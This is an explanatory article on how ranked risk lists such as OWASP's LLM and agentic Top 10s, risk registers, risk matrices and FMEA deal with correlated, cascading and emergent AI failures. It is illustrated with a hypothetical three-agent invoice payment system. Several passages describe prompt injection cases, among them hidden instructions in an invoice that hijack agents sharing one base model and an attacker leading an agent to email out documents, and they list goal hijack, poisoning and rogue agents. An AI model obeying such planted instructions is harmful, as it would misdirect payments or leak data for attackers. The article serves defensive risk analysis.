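# Ranked risk lists for AI systems with correlated and emergent failures

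## What a ranked risk list is and what it is for

A ranked risk list is a set of named risks in order of importance. The best-known public lists come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that first published its top ten web application risks in 2003 and now publishes top tens for AI systems too. Other lists are internal to an organisation and take the form of a risk register, which is a table of the risks it has identified, usually with a likelihood, a severity, an owner and a planned response for each.

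Ranked risk lists take little effort to produce, and companies can share them without much explanation. A finance director who would never open a technical safety analysis can still read ten headings, which helps explain why Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes OWASP's top tens as a common baseline in security programmes. But a list sets out risks one at a time, while AI systems increasingly consist of several models working together. Their failures may share a cause, or may come from interactions between parts that are each working as intended.

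### A payment system with three agents

Suppose a company receives emailed invoices from its suppliers. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can use software tools and take actions, reads each invoice and drafts a payment. Two more agents check the draft, and if neither objects, the payment goes out. All three agents may use the same base model, meaning the same trained network with different instructions. The company wants to avoid paying the wrong party.

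This imaginary company has an ordinary set-up. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates one entry in OWASP's list for agents with an attacker who tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents to outsiders. The shared base model is also realistic. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) say in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that a reviewer agent very often uses the same model as the writer agent, with a different prompt.

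### One row of a risk register

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a combination of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences. These are usually called likelihood and severity, though many risk registers call severity "impact". A likelihood needs a period or a number of uses attached to it, since 1% a year and 1% per invoice are very different risks.

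The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write this for AI agents as

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

that is, the probability of a violation times the average severity of the violations that do occur. They add that severity among agents is often heavy-tailed: most failures do no harm and a few are catastrophic. The average may then describe hardly any individual case.

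NIST's guidance on risk registers, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a hypothetical health database that would cost $1.3 million if attackers destroyed it and $2.5 million if they disclosed it. The chance of an attack is 70% and the chance that an attack succeeds is 30%, so the chance of a successful attack is 21%. Multiplying each loss by 21% gives an exposure of between $273,000 and $525,000, before any lawsuits or lost customers. The guidance also recommends writing each risk as a cause and its effect, so that everyone who reads the register has the same event in mind.

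A row for the payment system, with illustrative figures, might look like this:

| Priority | Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Exposure | Planned response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A fraudster sends an invoice with altered bank details; the drafting agent copies them and neither checker objects, so the company pays the wrong party | 0.5% a year | $400,000 | $2,000 a year | Phone the supplier before paying into any new account | Head of accounts payable |

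The 0.5% comes from multiplying two guesses, a 50% chance that a convincing fake gets past the drafting agent in a given year and a 1% chance that both checkers then miss it. The 1% assumes that each checker misses one bad draft in ten and that their misses are independent, so that 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The row has no column for such an assumption. Quinn and colleagues regard the register as a summary and want the analysis behind each row in a separate "risk detail record". A careful company would write the assumption down there, but fewer people will read it.

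Public top-ten lists leave out even more detail. OWASP gives readers names, descriptions and an order, but they have to work out likelihood and severity themselves, because OWASP cannot know what a wrong payment would cost a particular company.

### Correlated failures, common causes, cascades and emergent failures

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would. If the two checkers always miss the same drafts, the chance that both miss a bad one is 10% instead of 1%. The likelihood in the register row then rises from 0.5% to 5%, even though neither checker has become worse.

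Correlation of this kind is common among language models. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents, in which the first handed its work to the second, over 18,000 missions scored by fixed rules. When both agents were instances of one model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. Some of that may come from the handoff itself, since the second agent can fail because it received bad work. The better evidence for shared blind spots is that the association between the agents' failures fell significantly when the researchers used a different model for the second agent.

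Buying from a different vendor may help less than expected. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no significant further gain from changing the vendor when the models already differed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some contrary evidence, since it found that errors were more alike among models from one developer or on one base architecture. But it also found more correlation among the more accurate models, which are the ones a company would want to buy. Even a large and varied panel can do worse than its best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

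One explanation for correlated failures is a common cause, a single condition that makes several components fail at once. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective, and redundancy is the reason for having two checkers. If a fraudster hides a line of text in an invoice and the shared base model treats it as proof that the new account is genuine, all three agents will be fooled. On a larger scale, NIST uses the term "algorithmic monocultures" for the repeated use of one model in decisions such as hiring and lending, which exposes many institutions to the same failure.

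Agents built on different base models can still fail from a common cause. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) that such agents typically still share a prompt template, a source of evidence and overlapping training data. The three payment agents, for example, would all read the same invoice. One way to show these shared causes is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes behind it.

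In a cascade, a failure in one component triggers failures in others. The ISO definitions of common-cause failure collected in IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* exclude cascades, because they require that the failures are not consequences of each other. Say the drafting agent misreads a digit in an account number and saves the wrong number to the supplier's record. A checker compares the draft with the record, finds that they match, and approves the draft. Next month's invoice from the same supplier is then processed using the same corrupted record.

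Tunctürk and colleagues describe the general form of the problem, in which an upstream agent passes on a result that is wrong but well formed. They studied a pipeline that looks up official hazard statements for chemicals. One agent finds the web page, another captures it as images, and a third reads the statements from the images. Running three copies of the third agent can catch a reading mistake, but it wouldn't catch a wrong page, because all three copies would accurately read the same wrong page. Wrong beliefs, sensitive data and malicious instructions can also spread this way, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes them under "propagation and contagion".

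An emergent failure is a harmful outcome that arises from how components interact, and it can occur even when each component works as specified. Pan and colleagues give the case of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, but no component appears to have failed when examined alone. In the payment system, the designers might reasonably tell each checker to return no verdict on a document it cannot open, and tell the payment software to release money if it receives no objection. If a fake invoice arrives as an unreadable scan, neither checker returns a verdict and the software pays it.

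Engineers knew about this kind of accident long before language models existed. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson bases a hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, on the premise that unsafe interactions can cause accidents even when no component has failed. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* applies the same idea to AI agents, which may be unsafe together even if each is safe on its own.

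One incident can belong to several of these types at once, and a list can include any of them. OWASP's top ten for agents has an entry called "Cascading failures". Quinn and colleagues go further and want risks that arise from interdependence to be recorded in the same register as all other risks and handled by the same methods. Their examples are the 2003 power failure in the north-eastern United States, when several moderate events grew into a national emergency, and the 2008 banking crisis. A row can name a cascade, but it is much less clear that naming it and giving it its own likelihood and severity is enough to manage it.

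### Four jobs for one list

People use ranked risk lists for at least four purposes: raising awareness, deciding where effort goes, guiding tests, and assuring others that a system is safe. A list may serve one of these purposes well and another badly, so whether it works depends on what it is used for.

Awareness is the most modest of the four, and OWASP puts it first for its web list. Andrew van der Stock, who wrote the 2007 edition, told Pivot Point Security (2020) that the idea is to show people where they are most likely to get mugged. A list does this job if its readers learn of dangers they would otherwise have missed, even if it leaves out a great deal. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of its new list for language-model applications within 48 hours, which shows the list's reach but is weaker evidence of what anyone learned.

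A list used to decide where effort goes must also put the risks in the right order. In the same OWASP announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, took the third-place ranking of "Excessive Agency" (giving an agent more tools and permissions than is safe) as a sign of where enterprises should start. Working down the list should prevent more loss than spending the same money in some other order. The same standard applies to a register, but the stakes are higher because the company uses it to set its own budget. Giving the fraudulent invoice priority 7 means that the company should put six other risks ahead of it, and that ranking is only as reliable as the 0.5% figure it is based on.

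Many testers also work from lists. Gisela Hinojosa of the security-testing company Cobalt Labs, quoted in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), calls the web list the standard for training penetration testers, whom companies hire to find holes in their systems by attacking them. But OWASP calls its 2021 edition the "bare minimum" for penetration testing and recommends a separate verification standard, because the entries name risks, which testers can't always check. "Insecure Design", one of the ten, is beyond most forms of testing, and finding out whether a company's security logging works in practice requires interviewing staff and looking at past incidents. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) adds that half of the categories now cover more than 30 catalogued types of software weakness each, and calls it ill-advised to order a test "according to the Top 10".

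The important measure for testing is coverage, the share of the ways a system can fail that a method has identified or tested. A tester who worked through the agentic list entry by entry would probably try to trick each of the three payment agents, but might never encounter the case of the unreadable scan and the two silent checkers. Red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for harmful or unintended behaviour, gives testers more freedom to come across such a case but doesn't guarantee that they will.

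The hardest use of a ranked list is assurance, which means giving a customer, an auditor or a regulator grounds for believing that the system is safe enough. Many tools and schemes have been built around lists for this purpose. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) links the entries of the 2025 web list to numbered compliance controls. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) launched the agentic list together with an "Adoption Challenge" that offers organisations recognition and certification for putting it into practice.

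A company can use such tools to show that it has dealt with ten named risks. A claim of safety also covers the risks that nobody named and the ways the named ones combine. OWASP discourages even the narrower claim that a product fully covers its web top ten, because this is untrue, as some entries are beyond what any tool can detect. An auditor of the payment system would want to know how often all three agents are wrong about the same invoice, and ticking every entry on the list does not measure that.

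## How entries are chosen, scored and ranked

Anyone who compiles a ranked risk list has to decide what counts as an entry and how to order the entries, but readers usually see only the result. OWASP's list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) is a useful case because its 2026 edition was the first to combine a practitioner vote with records of real incidents, and the two sources differed sharply on two of the ten risks.

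### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026

The project decided its earlier lists by judgment alone. Its founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out, and that 2026 was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision.

For the new edition, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, which are programs that assign each record to a category. These sorted 6,639 of the records, and the other 1,075, or about 14%, lacked enough detail to sort. Hundreds of practitioners also voted on which risks matter most. The project's leaders combined this vote with the incident data, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight.

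Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, gives the ten entries in this order:

| Place | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Personal data, trade secrets or passwords getting out |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
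| 4 | Supply chain | Untrustworthy models, datasets or software from outside |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data or stored documents, for example to plant a backdoor |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use of computing, leading to outages or enormous bills |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong output that is credible enough for a person or program to act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Extraction of instructions and other text that users are not supposed to see |
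| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes that applications use to search documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Model output that reaches other software unchecked, where it may run as code |

ReversingLabs' wording puts misinformation sixth and unbounded consumption seventh, but SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* matches Invicti.

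OWASP (2026) calls the list a guide to "the most critical security risks", which could mean the most common, the most harmful or the hardest to prevent, so two practitioners who agree on the facts about a risk could still vote differently. An average also hides disagreement. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he was sceptical of excessive agency's high ranking because an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps.

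### What the 75/25 weighting does

The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they favoured the vote because they regard the list as a consensus product and didn't want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment. They think giving the data a quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a tier where opinion and evidence differ widely, but too little for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

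A calculation with invented scores shows how much protection this gives the vote. Suppose that every risk gets one score from 1 to 10 for the vote and another from 1 to 10 for its incidents:

combined score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

With the vote weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, a risk with a vote of 10 and an incident score of 1 gets 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75. A risk with a vote of 3 and an incident score of 10 gets 2.25 + 2.5 = 4.75, so it ranks lower despite having far more recorded incidents. Under equal weights, the scores would be 5.5 and 6.5, and the order would reverse. The two risks tie when the vote's weight is about 56%.

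On these scales, incident data can change the gap between two risks by at most 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 points, the same effect as a three-point difference in the vote. A risk that practitioners rated more than three points above another therefore ranks higher regardless of the incident data.

The stated weights can still mislead, because influence also depends on how widely the scores are spread. If practitioners gave every risk a score between 6 and 8, the vote could separate two risks by at most 1.5 points. Incident scores ranging from 1 to 10 could separate them by up to 2.25 points. Incidents would then affect the ranking more than the vote, despite having a third of the vote's weight.

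### Prompt injection and the effect of defence

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, though it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a "defense effect".

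The logic is sound as far as it goes. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

attempts × share that succeed × share that someone records.

The number of incidents in a database can't by itself show whether attacks are rare or are common but mostly stopped. If half of all successful attacks are recorded, the database will hold 50 incidents when attackers try 10,000 times and succeed 1% of the time, but also when they try only 100 times and always succeed. In the first case the defences are holding back a large threat and a company would be foolish to remove them, whereas in the second hardly anyone is attacking.

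The way language models take input also suggests that the threat hasn't gone away. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that instructions and data reach a model through the same channel. Database programmers can reliably keep commands apart from data, but nobody has an equivalent method for language models, so each defence makes a successful attack less likely without ruling it out.

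Other evidence fits OWASP's explanation less well. Companies also work hard to protect confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incident data. Wilson also says attackers are improving injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. That should lead to more successful attacks, unless the protection comes mainly from limits on what a fooled model can do.

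Labelling could also explain the low count. Prompt injection is a way into a system, and the harm usually appears as something else, such as leaked data or a payment to a fraudster. If a classifier files an incident under the harm, the case counts towards disclosure or excessive agency instead of injection. OWASP recognises that its entries belong to different stages of an attack. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten entries in rings, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final impacts at the centre.

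Reporting may matter as well. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely used products. If a fraudster fools the payment company's three agents with a hidden line in an invoice, there may be no product flaw to record, and the company has good reasons to keep quiet.

Invicti calls the low count "a measure of defensive spend", but this assumes what needs to be shown. Anyone could use the same explanation to defend a high ranking for any rarely recorded risk. The explanation is worth little unless it leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong.

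If OWASP's explanation is right, injection incidents should be common where defences are weak. Researchers could test this by comparing well-defended and poorly defended companies that use similar agents and report incidents under the same rules. If the poorly defended companies also had few incidents per agent, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. Researchers could also put undefended decoy agents online and count attempted attacks, and very few attempts would be further evidence against it.

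Another test would be to reread the 6,639 incidents in OWASP's existing records and label each one by how it began as well as by the harm it caused. If injection rose close to the top, labelling would explain much of the gap. If it stayed near the bottom, defence, under-reporting and a real scarcity of attacks would be likelier explanations.

Even if OWASP is right about defence, what a company should conclude depends on how well protected it already is. A company with no protection needs to know how dangerous injection would be without any, and the vote may be the better guide to that. If a company has already paid for strong protection, it needs to know what still gets through and where further spending would prevent the most loss. A low incident count is useful for that, whereas first place on the list may lead the company to overspend.

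### Misinformation and the limits of counting

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incident data. Invicti describes this gap as the widest on the list, and misinformation finished seventh.

OWASP explains that people now connect models to tools and other software, so "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". For example, when the drafting agent misreads a digit in an account number, money goes to the wrong place even though no attacker is involved. Invicti thinks many teams still judge the risk by how people used chatbots in the past.

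The voters' professional backgrounds may also have influenced how they voted. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Wilson, who co-led the project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. People who work on stopping attackers may not think first of a model that is simply wrong. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners are worried about, while the incident data show what has caused harm.

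But the incident data don't prove that the voters were wrong, because every incident counts equally, however much damage it does. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, which wastes three hours of an engineer's time. A thousand such incidents might do less damage than one successful attack on a payment system. The ranking also depends on the mix of databases. A collection of AI harms is likely to include many false answers, so adding more records from it would push misinformation up the ranking, while adding more from vulnerability databases would probably push it down.

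### Splitting and merging categories

Counts also depend on how the compilers define the categories. In a hypothetical database, misinformation might rank first with 240 incidents, followed by sensitive information disclosure with 200, excessive agency with 180 and hidden context exposure with 90.

Grouping the same incidents differently changes the ranking. Disclosure and hidden context exposure could reasonably be merged, since both concern information getting out, and the merged category would rank first with 290 incidents. If those two stay separate and misinformation is split into 130 cases in which a wrong answer misled a person and 110 in which it misled another program, disclosure ranks first, excessive agency second, and the two kinds of misinformation third and fourth.

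On a list limited to ten, splitting a category in two can also push another risk off the list. OWASP has to make such decisions in every edition. For 2026, it broadened an entry about leaked system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, into "hidden context exposure". It also moved tampering with fine-tuning, a later stage of training, under data and model poisoning. Such changes may well make the list clearer, but they also make a category's rank depend partly on its breadth, and a company can't necessarily address a broad category with a single measure.

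Redrawing categories can affect a vote as well, though for psychological reasons rather than arithmetical ones.

### The CWE Top 25 and the weight of frequency

Including severity can improve a ranking based only on counts. The non-profit MITRE does this in its CWE Top 25, which ranks the most dangerous types of software weakness in its catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The ranking uses the number of published vulnerabilities of each type and their average severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10.

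MITRE rescales both figures so that the lowest value among the weakness types becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then multiplies them:

score = 100 × (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count) × (severity − lowest severity) / (highest severity − lowest severity).

Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020) found in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* that in practice the formula strongly favoured frequency and almost ignored severity, although it appears to treat them equally. A few weakness types account for a huge number of vulnerabilities, so after rescaling most of the others have a frequency close to zero. Average severities are much more evenly spread and seldom differ enough to offset the gap in frequency.

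In an invented example, one weakness has 4,000 recorded vulnerabilities with an average severity of 6, and another has 400 with an average severity of 9.5. Across all types, the counts run from 20 to 4,000 and the average severities from 2 to 10. The common weakness has a rescaled frequency of 1 and a rescaled severity of 0.5, so it scores 50. The severe one has a rescaled frequency of 0.095 and a rescaled severity of 0.94, so it scores about 9.

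Galhardo and colleagues proposed taking the logarithm of the frequency twice before rescaling, which brings extreme values closer to the rest. In the invented example, this raises the severe weakness's rescaled frequency from 0.095 to 0.68 and its score to 64, so it ranks above the common weakness.

The double logarithm is a choice, and a reader who cares mostly about how often things go wrong might prefer the original formula. But the finding shows that a formula's designers may not know what it favors until someone tests it on real data. MITRE still used its original formula for the 2024 list.

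### The Agentic Top 10

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, eight months before the LLM list with the incident data. It covers models that act with tools and memory, while the LLM list treats the model as one component of an application. More than a hundred experts contributed, and their judgment decided the entries. In order, these are:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
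3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

Relying on experts made sense for such a new technology because they can foresee failures that haven't happened yet, while incident counts cover only failures that have already happened and been recorded. "Cascading failures" might never have made the list if OWASP had required a long record of them first. The drawback is that nobody can see where the experts' fears differ from actual losses. When OWASP compared practitioners' judgment with incidents for the LLM list, it found two large gaps, and it would be surprising if the agentic list had none.

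The agentic entries also differ in kind. Insecure communication between agents is a design weakness, and so a cause. The supply chain is a route in for attackers. Unexpected code execution and rogue agents (those that have departed from their intended purpose) are outcomes. A cascade is the way a failure spreads, whatever started it.

One fraudulent invoice could therefore fall under several entries. A hidden instruction changes the drafting agent's goal (first on the list). The agent then misuses its access to supplier records (second) and saves a false account number that affects later payments (sixth), and the checkers pass the error on (eighth). If the company scored these as four separate risks, it might count the same loss four times. Fixing the first might also remove much of the other three, but the company couldn't learn this from the order of the list.

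The LLM list has the same difficulty. According to Invicti, OWASP treats hidden context exposure mainly as an amplifier of other attacks, because an attacker who has read an application's instructions can write a better injection. The list ranks it eighth, alongside risks that cause harm directly, even though the exposure may be trivial on its own and its importance depends mostly on the application's other weaknesses.

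### Risk matrices

Companies usually fill in a risk register by estimating each risk's likelihood and severity, because they can't have hundreds of practitioners vote on their own risks and few have thousands of incidents to count. Where they lack exact figures, they often use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. A risk's cell determines its rating, which often has a colour from green to red.

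Suppose the payment company scores likelihood as 1 for anything below 1% a year and 2 for anything from 1% to 10%. It scores severity as 1 for losses below $10,000, 2 for losses from $10,000 to $100,000, and 3 for losses from $100,000 to $1 million. It then multiplies the two scores. The altered invoice, at 0.5% and $400,000, gets 1 × 3 = 3. A minor software fault with a 2% chance of costing $15,000 gets 2 × 2 = 4, so it ranks above the invoice. Yet the expected loss from the fault is $300 a year, compared with $2,000 for the invoice.

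Louis Anthony Cox (2008) analysed such errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that wide bands give the same rating to very different risks. In the payment company's matrix, a 0.9% chance of losing $900,000 and a 0.01% chance of losing $110,000 both score 3, though the expected loss from the first is more than 700 times as large.

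Cox also showed that people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because users of a matrix must enter a single severity even when the consequences are uncertain. For example, a wrong payment might cost $2,000 or $2 million. Two managers following the instructions might then enter different severities, one based on the typical loss and the other on the worst plausible loss.

Cox proved that when the frequency and severity of hazards are negatively correlated, so that more frequent hazards tend to be milder, a manager who uses a risk matrix can do worse than one who chooses at random. Such correlations are common. Payment systems, for example, make many small errors and few enormous ones.

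A two-by-two risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. A hazard is rated "low" if both scores are below 0.5 and "medium" if one of them is above 0.5. If every hazard's two scores add up to 0.75, every low hazard has a risk above 0.125 and every medium hazard has a risk below it. For example, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 is rated low and has a risk of 0.14, while one with a likelihood of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05 is rated medium and has a risk of 0.035. Ranking these hazards by their ratings would get every comparison between a low and a medium hazard wrong, which is worse than ranking them at random.

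The correlation in this result is between the register's likelihood and severity columns. It means that rows with a high likelihood tend to have a low severity, which can happen even if all the risks are independent. Correlated failures, such as two checkers missing the same fake invoice, are a separate problem. Cox discussed dependent risks in a 2009 paper.

The practical damage from the negative correlation is less clear. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested it in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, using data on infections from contaminated blood transfusions, where the more severe harms were less frequent. They compared risks estimated from recorded experience with the ratings from a matrix. The problem Cox had predicted appeared, but its practical extent was limited. They advised people to keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to decide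 by the ratings alone.

The medical data suggest that Cox's worst case, in which all the hazards lie along an unfavourable line, is possible but not typical. One dataset can't show that the problem is small everywhere, but a company that already has figures for likelihood and loss can avoid it by multiplying those figures directly.

### The risk priority number

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) adds a third score. Engineers list the ways in which each component can fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection, where 10 means that existing checks are very unlikely to catch it. The product is the risk priority number:

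RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

The detection score has an advantage over incident counts because it shows the effect of a company's checks. A frequent problem that the checks nearly always catch gets a high score for occurrence and a low one for detection. The same problem would look rare in a count of successful attacks.

Multiplying the scores is harder to defend, because they only put things in order, and a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4. Suppose the payment company scores a payment to a fraudster as 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and a wrongly formatted date as 3, 8 and 5. Both have an RPN of 120, though the first could cost $400,000 and the second is a nuisance. The scale is also coarser than its range of 1 to 1,000 suggests, because only 120 different values are possible.

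Carmakers have moved away from the RPN for such reasons. The 2019 FMEA handbook from AIAG and VDA, the American and German automotive industry associations, replaces it with a table of "action priorities" that gives the most weight to severity.

Both approaches still require a correct estimate of detection. If the payment company assumes that its two checkers make independent mistakes, it might give the fraud a detection score of 2, for an RPN of 8 × 3 × 2 = 48. If the checkers always miss the same cases, a score of 5 might be more realistic, which brings the RPN back to 120. A third problem with an RPN of 80 would rank above the fraud on the first assumption and below it on the second.

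## What a ranking hides when risks share causes

Even with accurate scores, a ranked risk list can be a poor guide to spending. Two common pieces of advice for spending a safety budget are to choose the set of measures with the greatest combined benefit, and to rank the measures and fund them from the top down until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) showed that the two conflict when the measures have uncertain but correlated effects, as they often do in practice. Its examples include scoring systems for terrorism, environmental hazards, weaknesses in information systems and business risks. Cox recommended portfolio optimisation, which compares whole sets of measures instead of scoring each one alone.

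A ranked risk list orders risks, not fixes, but a company that budgets from one will usually find a fix for each risk and make the fixes in the same order. This works badly when the value of a fix depends on which others the company makes, or when several risks can occur at once.

### Fixes that overlap

Suppose the payment company expects to lose 100 units of money a year and can afford two fixes. Fix A, phoning suppliers before paying into a new account, removes 60 units of expected loss. Fix B, holding such payments for a week so that the real supplier has time to complain, removes 55. Fix C, checking for duplicate invoices, removes 30. A would stop every fraud that B would stop, while C prevents different losses.

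| Fixes | Sum of separate scores | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 115 | 60 |
| A and C | 90 | 90 |
| B and C | 85 | 85 |

A manager who follows the ranking buys A and B, which removes 60 units. Buying A and C would remove 90. Buying B and C would also remove more than 60, even though it leaves out A, the best single fix.

B's score of 55 is correct in the sense that B would remove 55 units if the company did nothing else. But the manager who has already paid for A needs to know how much more B would remove. In this example, the manager might notice that the two scores add up to more than the company stood to lose. If B had instead removed 35 units, all of them among the 60 that A removes, the ranking would have been just as wrong, but the scores would have added up to only 95 and given no sign of the overlap.

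Entries in public lists such as OWASP's agentic one probably overlap in this way, so a company that buys a separate product for each entry may pay several times to stop the same fraud.

### Ten small risks with one cause

Correlation can also change how dangerous a set of risks is without changing any figure in the register. For example, ten risks that each have a 1% chance of occurring in a year might be independent, or they might all have one cause, such as a flaw in a shared base model, so that either all ten occur or none does.

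| | Independent | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no failure | 90.4% | 99% |
| Chance of exactly one | 9.1% | 0 |
| Chance of two or more | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance of all ten | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

The register has the same ten rows whether or not the risks share a cause. If they do, the company has more years without a failure, but in one year in a hundred it suffers ten times the harm of a single failure.

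A very large company might not care whether its risks share a cause. If ten failures cost exactly ten times as much as one, its average loss is the same either way, and it can cover a bad year with what it saves in good ones. A company that could absorb two failures but not three should care a great deal, because its chance of ruin is about 0.01% a year if the risks are independent and 1% if they share a cause, nearly 90 times as high. More generally, Keisler and Linkov (2011) note in *Managing a portfolio of risks* that a risk that is acceptable by itself may be unacceptable to someone who already faces a good chance of a significant loss.

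Cox's argument about correlated measures also applies here. If a company cares only about its average loss, and the savings from its fixes can be added together, correlation between the fixes makes no difference, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Cox instead judged measures by expected utility, which can give a ruinous loss more weight than its size in money alone would.

For example, a company might be choosing two of three fraud controls. Two are filters that would each save 10 units if they work, with a 50% chance of working. Both use the same base model, so they work together or fail together. The third is a manual procedure that would save 9 units, also with a 50% chance, independently of the filters. The ranking puts the two filters first. Together they save 10 units on average, but there is a 50% chance that they save nothing. One filter plus the manual procedure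 saves 9.5 units on average, with a 25% chance of saving nothing. A cautious company could sensibly accept the slightly lower average to halve the chance of saving nothing.

Ranking also makes it easy to overlook the best remedy. Ten risks at 1% may all sit near the bottom of the register, each too small to justify much spending. Replacing the model they share could address all ten, but unless the register lists that common cause in its own row, people would judge the replacement as a fix for only one small risk.

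### Two open routes

Now suppose a fraudster can redirect a supplier's payments in two ways, by emailing a fake invoice or by logging in to the company's supplier website with a stolen password. The expected loss from this fraud is 80 units. Closing only one route achieves nothing, because the fraudster takes the other, but closing both removes all 80 units. Another fix, unrelated to the fraud, removes 10 units.

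When each fix is scored separately, closing the email route or the website route scores 0, and the unrelated fix scores 10. If the company has money for one fix, it should buy the unrelated one. If it has money for two, it should close both routes, which removes 80 units. If it follows the ranking instead, it buys the unrelated fix and closes only one route, which removes 10 units.

No single order of priority is right for both budgets. Brown and colleagues call this a serious flaw of priority lists in a 2006 paper on defending infrastructure, which Morton, an engineer at Northwestern University, quotes in the slides *My Approach to Research*. Anyone who follows such a list assumes that the best set of n + 1 actions is the best set of n plus one more, but "the two sets may have nothing in common".

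Real attackers don't switch routes so freely. Stealing a password takes more work than sending an invoice, so closing the email route alone would probably deter some of them, and might score 15 units instead of 0. The sum of the separate scores would then rise somewhat, but would still be far below the 80 units that the two measures achieve together.

### When a ranking is sound

These examples were chosen to make ranking do badly, and it does better under many budgets. Buying from the top of the list gives the best result for any budget if the risks are independent, the effects of fixes add up, and every fix costs the same. For fixes with different costs, Keisler and Linkov recommend ranking by value per unit of cost, provided that the risks affect each other only by competing for money. They add that a company should manage two risks together if its best decision about one could depend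 on what it does about the other or on what happens with the other.

Ranking by value per unit of cost can still go wrong when fixes are large and indivisible. Suppose a company has a budget of 10. One fix costs 6 and removes 60 units of risk, while two others cost 5 each and remove 45 each. The first has the best ratio, but after buying it the company can't afford either of the others. Buying those two instead would have removed 90 units.

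Lists also have a practical advantage when nobody knows the budget in advance. Morton describes a nuclear plant in South Texas whose risk department picks about 50 projects a year from a list of 600 and ranks them for the plant's owners. The cut-off can move during the year, and the owners can then stop sooner or go further down the list. Finding the best set of 50 directly would mean choosing among more than 10⁷⁰ possibilities.

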